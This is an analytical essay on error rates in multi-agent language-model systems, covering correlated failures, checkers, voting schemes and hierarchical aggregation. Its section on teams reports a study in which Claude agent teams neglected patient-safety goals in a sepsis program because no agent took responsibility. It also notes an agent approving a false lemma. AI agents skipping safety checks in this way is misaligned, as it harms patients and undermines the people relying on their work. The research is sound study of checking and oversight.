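The floor can be estimated without ρ by counting the books that most copies get wrong. Running eleven workers on each of 1,000 books takes 11,000 lookups. Running one worker on every book, and ten more only on the twenty or so it gets wrong, takes about 1,200. The first worker has at least an even chance of being wrong on any book that most copies get wrong, so on average this method finds at least half of those books. Doubling the number found therefore gives a cautious estimate.

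Measured correlations predict how committees perform. Li and Hai used half of their items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, then predicted committees' losses on the other half. Losses counted both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

### Reducing shared failures

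If two workers use different models, A and B, each has its own error rate on every book. The probability that both are wrong is

e_A × e_B + (covariance of θ_A and θ_B)

The second term is small if the books that mislead one model do not mislead the other. If it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the two models' errors were independent. The benefit of using two workers therefore depends on whether they are likely to err on different books, and differences in name, wording or temperature don't ensure that.

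Mixing models has a measurable but limited effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič built mixed teams from five models of similar accuracy, and these had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of a single model. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Giving each worker a different method for breaking down the problem reduced error by 4.6%, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, changing the prompt made almost no difference.

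In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) study which models to choose when there is money for only a few. The most accurate models are the best choice if errors are independent, but when errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be more useful if it fails on different questions. They therefore add models one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes the most new information. This worked better than taking the most accurate models on two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews. They also prove that when all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, the best possible way of combining their answers has the same error floor as Li and Hai's majority vote.

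Another option is to let each family of models vote internally and then give each family one vote. On one benchmark, Bugaud found that the best model was right but outvoted on 2.5% of questions. Voting by family recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on those questions, but it lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, which cancelled the benefit. A version that gave better families more weight gained 0.5 points on that benchmark but lost 0.6 on another.

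A shared cause can also lie outside the model. If all three workers read the same misleading web page, they may all return its wrong year even if they run different models. A worker that consults a library catalogue instead might avoid the error. Suppose web pages cause half of the shared failures in the example system, and having workers use different sources removes that half. The floor then falls from 0.6% to 0.3%, and three votes per book give a correct table 87% of the time instead of 82%.

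That argument comes from the model, and few experiments have tested it. Manrique and colleagues recommend giving models authoritative legal sources rather than polling more models, but they tested every model without such sources. Fortuna and Bertalanič list retrieving facts for each question as untested. They did try giving the models a calculator, which made the estimates worse. The models' mistake was in choosing which quantities to multiply, not in the arithmetic, and the calculator accurately multiplied the wrong quantities.

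The brief is another shared cause of mistakes, and the orchestrator controls it entirely. When an orchestrator asked for a film called *The Calamity Club*, a hundred workers, each from a different model family, could all have searched for a film. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures they found to an ambiguous passage in the specification that every agent received. Sending the original request to at least some of the workers would remove the orchestrator's wording as a shared cause, but not any ambiguity in the request itself. A checker that works from the same brief or runs on the same model as the workers can miss the same mistakes they do.

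## Adding checks and choosing what to check

Suppose a checker reads every year that a worker returns and either accepts it or rejects it. If it rejects a year, a new worker looks up the book again. The checker's recall, q, is the share of wrong years it catches. A wrong year can still reach the lead in two ways. The checker can miss it, with probability e(1 − q), or the checker can catch it and the new worker can err as well, with probability qe². The second term assumes that the new worker errs independently and that nobody checks the retry. The remaining error rate is

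e(1 − q) + qe²

With e = 0.02 and q = 0.8, this is 0.0040 + 0.0003 = 0.0043. The probability that all twenty years reach the leads correctly is then 0.917. After accounting for errors by the leads and the orchestrator, the probability that the table is right is 0.86 instead of 0.63.

| Recall | Error rate per year | Chance of a correct table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 1.22% | 0.74 |
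| 0.8 | 0.43% | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.24% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.93 |

Nearly all the remaining errors are ones the checker missed, so more retries add little. If the checker also examined every retry, and workers kept trying until it accepted a year, the error rate would be e(1 − q)/(1 − eq), or 0.0041. Checking the leads and the merge too, with the same recall of 0.8, helps more and raises the chance of a correct table to 0.91.

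The retry may repeat the mistake, especially if the same model searches the web again. If the error correlation is 0.3, a worker errs on 31% of the books that another worker got wrong. Checking only the workers then gives a correct table 79% of the time instead of 86%.

### False alarms

A checker can also reject right answers. If it rejects a share f of them, the retry turns some into wrong ones, which adds (1 − e) × f × e to the error rate. The three terms simplify to

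e − e(1 − e)(q − f)

The check therefore lowers the error rate only if q is greater than f. A checker that rejects years at random has q = f and leaves the error rate unchanged.

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the chance of a correct table is 0.85, barely lower than without false alarms. False alarms mainly add work. The checker rejects 6.5% of the years, and about three quarters of those were correct.

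False alarms do more damage if a rejection makes the next attempt worse. In Yang's model of retries that keep the failed attempt in context, the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high on the second attempt as on the first. If that ratio applied to whole lookups, the chance of a correct table would fall to 0.72. Giving the retry to a new worker that sees only the original brief avoids this problem.

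### A checker that shares the workers' mistakes

If a misleading web page caused a worker's error, a checker that searches the web may find the same page and accept the year. Let s be the share of errors whose cause the checker shares, and suppose it catches none of them. Its effective recall is then

(1 − s) × q

If the checker misses half the errors because it shares their cause, and has a recall of 0.8 on the rest, its effective recall is only 0.4. The chance of a correct table is then 0.74, so the check gives less than half the improvement it would with a recall of 0.8 on all errors.

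A second checker of the same kind hardly helps. Together the two might catch 96% of the half of the errors whose causes they don't share, but they would still miss the other half. Adding it raises the effective recall to 0.48 and the chance of a correct table to 0.76. Replacing the original checker with one that has the same recall but shares none of the causes, perhaps because it uses a library catalogue, raises the chance to 0.86.

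### Measuring recall with planted errors

At e = 0.02, it takes about 5,000 lookups to collect 100 natural errors. Planting errors is faster. One can take 200 years known to be right, change half of them, and give all 200 to the checker in random order. If the checker rejects 80 of the altered years and 5 of the others, the estimates are q = 0.8 and f = 0.05.

The 95% interval for q then runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. If we ignore false alarms, this range gives a 0.83 to 0.89 chance of a correct table. By the 3/n rule, a checker that caught all 100 planted errors could still have a true recall as low as 97%.

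Software engineers call this method error seeding, and they also use it to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the checker rejects the years from 16 of 1,000 ordinary lookups, and all 16 are wrong. If its recall is 0.8, the lookups probably produced about 20 wrong years, so the checker missed about four.

Both estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If someone changes 1937 to 1951 at random, probably no web page supports the new date, and a quick search exposes it. Web pages often do support real errors. A checker that shares the cause of half the real errors could therefore score 0.8 on random changes, although its effective recall is 0.4. It is safer to plant wrong answers that workers have actually given.

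The same method can show whether a model notices its own mistakes. In Serval's ledger experiment, the model never corrected the planted numbering error in 20 runs without a reminder, so its recall for that error was probably below 14%.

### Checks that bring new information

Asking another language model to judge the answers is the easiest check to add, but it may contribute little. Yang and colleagues found that a model acting as judge averaged 55.8% accuracy across four multi-agent designs and four sets of questions, compared with 56.3% for a majority vote. These tests used small models, and stronger judges may do better.

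Giving the judge a more specific task helped. Yang and colleagues lined up the agents' reasoning, found the points where it diverged, and asked the judge to compare the next few steps on each side. They also trained the judge on examples in which the more popular answer was not reliably the right one. Average accuracy rose to 59.5%. A majority vote, by definition, fails on every question where the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right. On those questions, the method chose the right answer 65% of the time in school mathematics and 82% of the time in competition problems.

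This method uses evidence that a vote discards, but it adds no outside information. If every worker read the same misleading page, their reasoning may never diverge, which would leave the judge with nothing to compare. A checker with no new information can bring a system closer to the lowest error rate that its existing information allows, but it can't lower that limit, as Ao and colleagues proved.

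Running a program provides new information because the result doesn't depend on any model's prediction. So does looking up a book in a catalogue that the worker didn't use. But tests can be wrong for the same reason as the code they check. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, many agents calculated the wrong kind of circle. An agent that misread the specification that way would probably write tests that the incorrect code passes.

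### A machine-checked proof

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. They used Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The agents repeatedly split statements into smaller ones, much as an orchestrator splits a task. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the eleven-day run, the final theorem rests on 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

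These theorems are in series because the final proof needs all of them. If each had a one in a thousand chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would have about a 1.5 in ten trillion chance of being right. For the proof to have a 90% chance of being right without a check, the error rate per theorem would have to be below about four in a million.

Lean's recall for invalid proofs is practically 1. With q = 1, the error rate after repeated attempts, e(1 − q)/(1 − eq), is zero for any e below 1. An agent whose attempts fail half the time needs two attempts per theorem on average, but it doesn't pass any invalid proofs upward, so its errors don't compound.

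Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. A misstated intermediate theorem can only waste effort, since agents can't prove it if it's false, and if it's true but useless, it won't help prove the theorem above it. But the statement at the top has to be right. People wrote that single line, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a separate program confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's main mathematics library.

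To avoid wasted effort, agents usually reviewed statements before anyone tried to prove them. These reviews were much less reliable than Lean. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing about a case that it should have calculated. Another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample before anyone used the lemma in a proof.

Checking every theorem separately could also miss circular reasoning. The platform verified each theorem assuming that the theorems it relied on were true, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have passed. After the run, the team recompiled the whole proof from source and checked that the dependencies contained no loops.

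A proof checker also can't ensure that agents finish a proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. A platform solved this by recording which statements still needed proof. In a later experiment, one lead and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours using a shared database instead of that platform. They started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, and a grader checked what they submitted. Under the product rule, a fan-out of 999 would almost certainly fail if the orchestrator had to trust every reply.

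### Choosing which votes to check

Most tasks have no check as easy to run and reliable as Lean, so an orchestrator may be able to check only some results. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows that when several workers vote on each result, checking the closest votes can be the wrong choice if the workers share a cause of error.

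The model has nine workers who each vote yes or no. Each normally errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading document they all read, makes each worker err much more often. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict. The table uses the model's formula to show how often the majority is wrong at each split of the vote.

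| Vote | Majority wrong if workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Majority wrong if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the more severe case, a unanimous vote is the least trustworthy result. During a shared failure, all nine workers are wrong together with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.39, or in 3.9% of all cases. Under ordinary conditions, they are all right with probability 0.8⁹ = 0.13, or in 12.1% of all cases. Almost all unanimous votes arise in one of these two ways, so about a quarter of them are wrong.

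Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared several rules that each check about a quarter of cases. The close-vote rule checks cases where the vote splits 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

| Rule | Final error, 80% in a shared failure | Final error, 90% in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random checks | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Largest expected benefit first | 7.93% | 6.73% |

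Checking close votes is the best rule with the moderate failure, but with the severe failure it is worse than choosing at random, because most of the checks go to votes of 6 to 3, which are the most reliable. In that case, the best rule is to check unanimous votes first and then votes of 5 to 4.

These results depend on the verifier not sharing the failure. If the verifier is always wrong during a moderate shared failure, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checks. Checking only 5-to-4 votes still lowers the error rate a little, to 10.39%.

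These results come from exact calculations, not from tests of language models, and they assume that every check requires the same resources. To find out which case applies to a real system, Krishnamaneni and Kurni advise measuring the error rates of the majority and the verifier on labelled examples at each vote margin. This includes labelling some examples with unanimous votes, even though labelling those seems least necessary.

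Suppose three workers in the example system vote on each book and their errors follow the common-cause model with ρ = 0.3. About 4% of books produce a split vote. The majority is wrong on 2% of the split votes and 0.6% of the unanimous ones, so a check is more likely to find an error on a split vote. But because unanimous votes are much more common, they account for 88% of the wrong years that survive voting. An orchestrator that checks only split votes can therefore remove at most 12% of those errors.

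### The scaling study's error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These figures don't mean that the teams made 17.2 or 4.4 times as many errors as a single agent, so they may not directly measure how much an orchestrator's checks reduce errors.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It aimed to give every design the same computing budget. The independent teams had three agents that never communicated, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator directed three agents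 over up to five rounds and combined their work. In the decentralized teams, three agents debated. The hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct contact between agents.

| Design | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
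| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The amplification of 17.2 therefore can't be a ratio of task failure rates. In January 2026, a Google article about *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The current version of the paper defines it as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs. Both descriptions use the same values, 17.2 and 4.4. The current version also defines a ratio of task failure rates and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3, although the average success rates in the table give 0.98 to 1.18.

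The January version of the article covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and its statistical model explained 51% of the variation in performance. The later version covers 260 configurations, and its model explains 37% of the variation in data it was not fitted to, or 41% with a different measure of ability. A simpler model that uses only the AI models' general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. In the full model, which also includes other measures of coordination, error amplification has no significant effect (p = 0.66).

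The comparison also doesn't isolate checking. The orchestrator divided the task, gave instructions in each round and wrote the final answer, and any of these could explain why centralized teams did better than independent ones. Separating the effects would require an orchestrator that does everything else but accepts every report unread. The independent teams don't show the value of redundancy either, because nothing compared their answers.

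Another figure from the study, the reduction in factual errors, is closer to a recall. Teams whose agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. If checking and one retry caused the whole reduction, q(1 − e) would equal 0.227, which implies a recall of roughly a quarter when errors are rare. But the effect of a team varied greatly with the task. Centralized teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on financial analysis and lowered it from 57% to 28% on planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

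### Teams that check less

Recall also depends on whether anyone carries out the check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single Claude agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

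With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Programmers tended to keep to their own modules, so a fault in the combined program could be nobody's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when they thought others were present.

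Across all five models, single agents scored an estimated 24.1 points higher than teams on the share of sepsis cases caught. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84% of it. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels. On a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, the gap was smaller, at 3 to 17 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of that gap for only one model.

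The experiment measured how agents chose between conflicting goals, not how often they made honest mistakes, so its percentages can't serve as values of q. But the same three stages apply to any check:

effective recall = P(someone checks) × P(they notice the error) × P(they get it fixed)

Here the second and third probabilities apply only if the previous stage has happened. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the effective recall is 0.73 and the example system produces a correct table 84% of the time. If they are all 0.7, the effective recall is 0.34 and the table is correct 72% of the time.

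Adding checkers can reduce the share of errors caught. One checker with a recall of 0.8 catches 80% of errors. If there are two such checkers and each examines an independently chosen random half of the results, trusting the other to do the rest, each catches 40% and together they catch 1 − 0.6² = 64%.

In the experiments, reviews did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the project manager, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. This raised the teams' scores on the sepsis task by an average of 31.8 points. It worked less well on the news task with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.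 All the teams consisted of Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

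## Passing votes up through several levels

Nine workers judge whether a claim is true, and each independently errs 20% of the time. If the orchestrator reads all nine verdicts and takes the majority, it errs 1.96% of the time. In a hierarchy, three leads might each collect three verdicts and forward only the majority verdict. Each lead then errs with probability 3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ = 0.104. The orchestrator takes the majority of the three leads' verdicts, so the same formula applied to 0.104 gives its error rate, 3.02%, which is about 1.5 times the flat vote's rate.

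The difference comes from close votes. Four wrong votes out of nine win the layered vote if two leads receive two each, which happens in 27 of the 126 arrangements. Five wrong votes lose it if one lead receives three and the other leads receive one each, which also happens in 27 of 126 arrangements. When workers are usually right, four wrong votes are more common than five, so layering turns about 1.4% of cases from right to wrong and only 0.35% from wrong to right. More levels make this worse. With four levels and three votes at each, 16 well-placed wrong votes out of 81 are enough to win.

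Each lead can fix this by forwarding its vote count, such as 2 to 1, instead of its verdict. The orchestrator can then add up the counts and get the same result as the flat vote.

Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove that a flat vote is more accurate than a layered one with any number of levels, if the voters are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. In a large two-level vote, the loss of accuracy is greatest when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits Boland with an earlier proof for two levels, and with the result that many small groups do better than a few large ones. The difference between small and large groups can be tiny. With 15 workers who each err 20% of the time, five groups of three err 0.96% of the time and three groups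 of five err 0.97%, compared with 0.42% for a flat vote.

A layered vote can be more accurate than a flat one if the workers under each lead share a source of error that the other groups don't. With an error correlation of 0.3 within each group of three and none between groups, the layered vote errs 4.8% of the time and the flat vote 5.4%. The two error rates are equal at a correlation of about 0.14. Böttcher and Kernell describe a related exception, in which groups differ in both accuracy and how often their members vote. For example, three workers with a bad source might all return the same wrong verdict, while two groups with a good source lose most of their members to timeouts and return one right verdict each. The wrong verdict then wins the flat vote by 3 to 2, and the right one wins the layered vote by 2 to 1.

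### Why use levels at all

An orchestrator that knows which group each verdict came from could compute the layered vote itself whenever that rule is better. More generally, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) prove in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* that a centre that reads every report can do at least as well as any hierarchy that passes those reports on.

This result, like the similar theorem by Ao and colleagues, assumes a centre with unlimited context. If an orchestrator can read 200,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, it has room for at most 100 reports. With 100 leads that each read 100 reports, it can draw on 10,000 workers. Anchan and Sen point out that Liu and colleagues treat this limit as a hard cap. In the ledger experiment, however, accuracy fell gradually as the context grew, so leads might help before the orchestrator's context is full. But this argument applies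 to long reports, since thousands of one-word verdicts fit in a single context and a program can count any number of them.

### The gain from each level

Liu and colleagues calculate how accuracy changes from level to level when there are two possible verdicts. They measure it by the bias, μ, which is 0 for guesses and 1 for verdicts that are always right:

μ = 2 × P(right) − 1

Each lead receives b verdicts (b is its fan-in) and forwards the majority verdict. The message fidelity, γ, is 1 minus twice the share of verdicts that the recipient misreads. At a fidelity of 0.9, the recipient reverses one verdict in 20. Misreading multiplies the bias by γ, because it makes some right verdicts wrong and fewer wrong ones right.

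For three independent verdicts with bias u, the voting formula becomes

f(u) = 1.5u − 0.5u³

To allow for shared failures, the model gives the verdicts that reach each lead a common cause with probability ρ, and the vote then changes nothing. The bias at the next level up is therefore

μ_next = ργμ + (1 − ρ) × f(γμ)

When μ is close to zero, f(u) is close to f′(0) × u, where f′(0) is the slope of f at zero. Each level then multiplies the bias by

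α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f′(0))

The slope is 1.5 for a fan-in of three and 1.875 for five, and it grows roughly with the square root of the fan-in.

The proportional gain is largest for weak verdicts and shrinks as the bias rises. If α is 1 or less, every level therefore lowers the bias, and accuracy sinks towards 50%. If α is above 1, levels improve weak verdicts and accuracy approaches a settling point, from below or from above. For a fan-in of three, the bias at that point is

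μ* = √(2(α − 1) / ((1 − ρ)γ³))

With ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, α = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 1.5) = 1.215, and the bias settles at 0.918, or 95.9% accuracy. With ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.8, α = 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5) = 0.96, so there is no settling point above chance. The table shows the verdict's accuracy after each number of levels, for workers who are 80% or 98% accurate.

| Levels | α = 1.215, workers 80% | α = 1.215, workers 98% | α = 0.96, workers 80% | α = 0.96, workers 98% |
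|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 97.0% | 77.7% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 96.5% | 75.7% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 96.1% | 72.5% | 80.5% |
| Unlimited | 95.9% | 95.9% | 50% | 50% |

Even in the better case, when workers are 98% accurate, the hierarchy's answer is less accurate than a single worker's, because the leads misread more verdicts than the votes can correct. If the orchestrator misreads fewer than about 1% of replies, it would do better to ask one of these workers directly.

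In the worse case, accuracy collapses slowly. Starting from 98%, it is still 70% after ten levels, which would require 59,049 workers. For a hierarchy of two or three levels, the accuracy lost at each level is what matters, and α is a poor guide to that loss when the workers are accurate. Raising the fan-in to five lifts α from 0.96 to 1.08, above the threshold, but accuracy then settles at only 79%.

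Liu and colleagues also compare a hierarchy with a single agent using the same number of tokens. For weak verdicts, the hierarchy's bias grows as the number of workers to the power s = ln α / ln b, which is 0.18 when α = 1.215 and b = 3. If a single agent's bias grows faster than this as it uses more tokens, longer reasoning is better than a hierarchy. Under majority voting, s cannot exceed one half, even with perfect messages and independent errors.

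### One cause for every worker

The model draws shared failures independently at each level, so it overstates the accuracy of deep hierarchies. With perfect messages (γ = 1) and a fan-in of three, α is 1.5 − 0.5ρ, which is above 1 for every ρ below 1, and the settling point is perfect accuracy. But if one cause affects every worker, a hierarchy has the same shared-failure floor of ρe as a flat vote.

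The next table compares the two assumptions for workers who err 20% of the time, with ρ = 0.3, perfect messages and a fan-in of three.

| Levels | Workers | Error if each level draws its own shared failures | Error if one cause affects all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 81 | 1.2% | 6.0% |

At two levels the choice hardly matters, but at four the model understates the error rate by a factor of five.

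The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' formulas for numerical estimates. In the formula for an orchestrator that averages estimates directly, the error variance is at least ρ times a single worker's, however many workers there are. In the formula for a deep tree with perfect messages, the variance falls to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that a tree can't be more accurate than a centre that reads everything, so the two formulas must describe workers with different patterns of error.

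The model omits the fact that leads become more alike than their workers, because averaging reduces the workers' separate errors but keeps the shared one. If any two workers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.56 between averages of three workers, 0.79 between averages of nine, and 0.92 between averages of 27. The model uses 0.3 at every level. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore measure the correlation ρ separately at each level, between the verdicts that reach the same recipient.

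No experiment with language models has tested the threshold. Liu and colleagues checked it by simulating votes with a fan-in of five, a fidelity of 0.6 and workers who were right 52.5% of the time. The simulated votes followed the model's own rules, so their agreement with the formula confirms the algebra but is not evidence of how agents behave. Liu and colleagues also argue that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found the same bottlenecks, but their comparison is only qualitative.

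The fidelity, at least, is easy to measure. Liu and colleagues suggest giving a sender known verdicts to put into messages of a fixed length, then counting how many a recipient misreads. If the recipient misreads 5 of 100, γ is about 0.9.

### When the voter itself makes mistakes

So far the leads have sometimes misread verdicts but always counted them correctly. Von Neumann let the voting component fail too. If three independent inputs are each wrong with probability η, and the voter reverses the majority with probability v, the output is wrong with probability

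v + (1 − 2v)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated over many levels, with independent errors among the inputs to every vote, the error rate settles at

η = ½ × (1 − √((1 − 6v)/(1 − 2v))) ≈ v + 3v²

If each voter errs 1% of the time, the final error rate is about 1.03%, and if each errs 8% of the time, it is 10.7%. The square root has a positive argument only if v is below one sixth. At or above that threshold, the output's error rate moves closer to 50% with each level, however good the original inputs were.

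Liu and colleagues' condition gives the same threshold. A lead that reverses its verdict with probability v before sending it has the same effect as a message with fidelity 1 − 2v. With ρ = 0 and a fan-in of three, α is 1.5 × (1 − 2v), which is above 1 only if v is below one sixth. For larger fan-ins, the limit on v is ½ × (1 − 1/f′(0)), or 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) also extends von Neumann's threshold to larger votes.

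Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the output's error rate is at most v + 3η. This bound is higher than η, so a level may add errors instead of removing them.

The one-sixth threshold applies when all three inputs should agree. A computation also has steps that combine different inputs, and an error in any of those inputs can spoil the output. Von Neumann alternated such steps with votes and showed that this keeps errors under control if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time. For a final error rate of 2%, each component can fail at most 0.41% of the time. The number of components roughly triples with each additional step in the longest chain, so ten steps multiply it by about 59,000. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) distinguishes the denoising threshold, for inputs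 that should agree, from the computation threshold, for steps that combine different inputs. It also studies components with more than two possible outputs, which are closer to workers who return years.

Later work closed the gap between the limits. According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), Hajek and Weller, and then Evans and Schulman, kept the majority vote but used a different component for the computing steps. This raised the computation threshold for three inputs to one sixth and gave a sharp threshold for every odd number of inputs. Pippenger had earlier proved that some limit must exist. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives his bound for components with k inputs as ½ − 1/(2k), or one third for k = 3. The bound applies to formulas, which are networks where each component's output goes to only one other component,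 as a worker's report does in a hierarchy.

In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the error rate stays below some fixed number under one half, however long the computation. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) notes that one can then repeat the whole computation and take a majority vote of the outputs, which makes the error rate fall exponentially with the number of repetitions. But this requires a final vote that doesn't fail.

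As von Neumann stated, a system can't be more reliable than the component that produces its final output. He got around this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires and reading the bundle as "yes" if nearly all of them were active and "no" if nearly none were, so that no single failure could change the answer. The method also required shuffling the wires between votes so that copies of one output didn't all reach the same voter. Engineers faced the same difficulty in real machines, and R. E. Lyons analysed computers with three copies of each module and voting circuits that could also fail.

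### Counting with a program or merging by judgement

An orchestrator that reads several reports and writes down what it takes to be their consensus is a voter that can fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* writes the error rate of such a system as

v + (1 − v) × P(majority wrong)

The formula has 1 − v where von Neumann's has 1 − 2v because it assumes that a failed merge never turns a wrong majority into a right answer. As with an imperfect selector, extra workers can't bring the error rate below v.

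The paper applies the formula to three models that read a chemical's hazard statements from a regulator's web page. In repeated tests on nine substances, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. A voting program kept every statement that at least two of the models reported. If that program fails in 0.1% of cases, the paper estimates a system error rate of 3.6% to 6.2%, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. If it failed in 5% of cases, the estimate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, erasing most of the advantage over Gemini. GPT-5-mini alone, with an error rate of no more than 3.6%, does at least as well as the vote in either case.

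With a program counting three votes per book, the example system produced a correct table 92% of the time. If a lead judges the consensus instead and gets it wrong for one book in 100, the error rate per year rises from 0.0012 to 0.0112, and the chance of a correct table falls to 75%. Unlimited votes would raise that chance only to 77%. If the lead gets the consensus wrong for one book in 50, the error rate is 0.0212, slightly worse than asking one worker and copying the reply. With e = 0.02, three votes help only if whoever merges them errs on fewer than 1.9% of books.

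A program can count all sixty replies directly and copy the winning years into the table. It makes practically no errors of its own and has no context to fill, so it doesn't need leads, and the leads and the merge no longer add errors. The table is then right 97.7% of the time with independent workers, and 87% of the time with the common-cause model and ρ = 0.3, instead of 82% with leads and a merge.

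The program needs replies it can match, and it can't judge evidence. If two workers cite a fan site and one cites a library catalogue, the program accepts the fan site's year, whereas an orchestrator that reads the reports might choose the catalogue's. But an orchestrator can also rely on its memory and overrule a right answer, as in the case Stojanovska and colleagues traced. With three independent votes, the accepted year is wrong for one book in about 840. An orchestrator that wrongly overrules one right year in 500 adds more errors than it removes, even if it corrects every wrong year. With ρ = 0.3, the accepted year is wrong for one book in 146, so an orchestrator with better evidence than the workers can correct more errors by overruling them.
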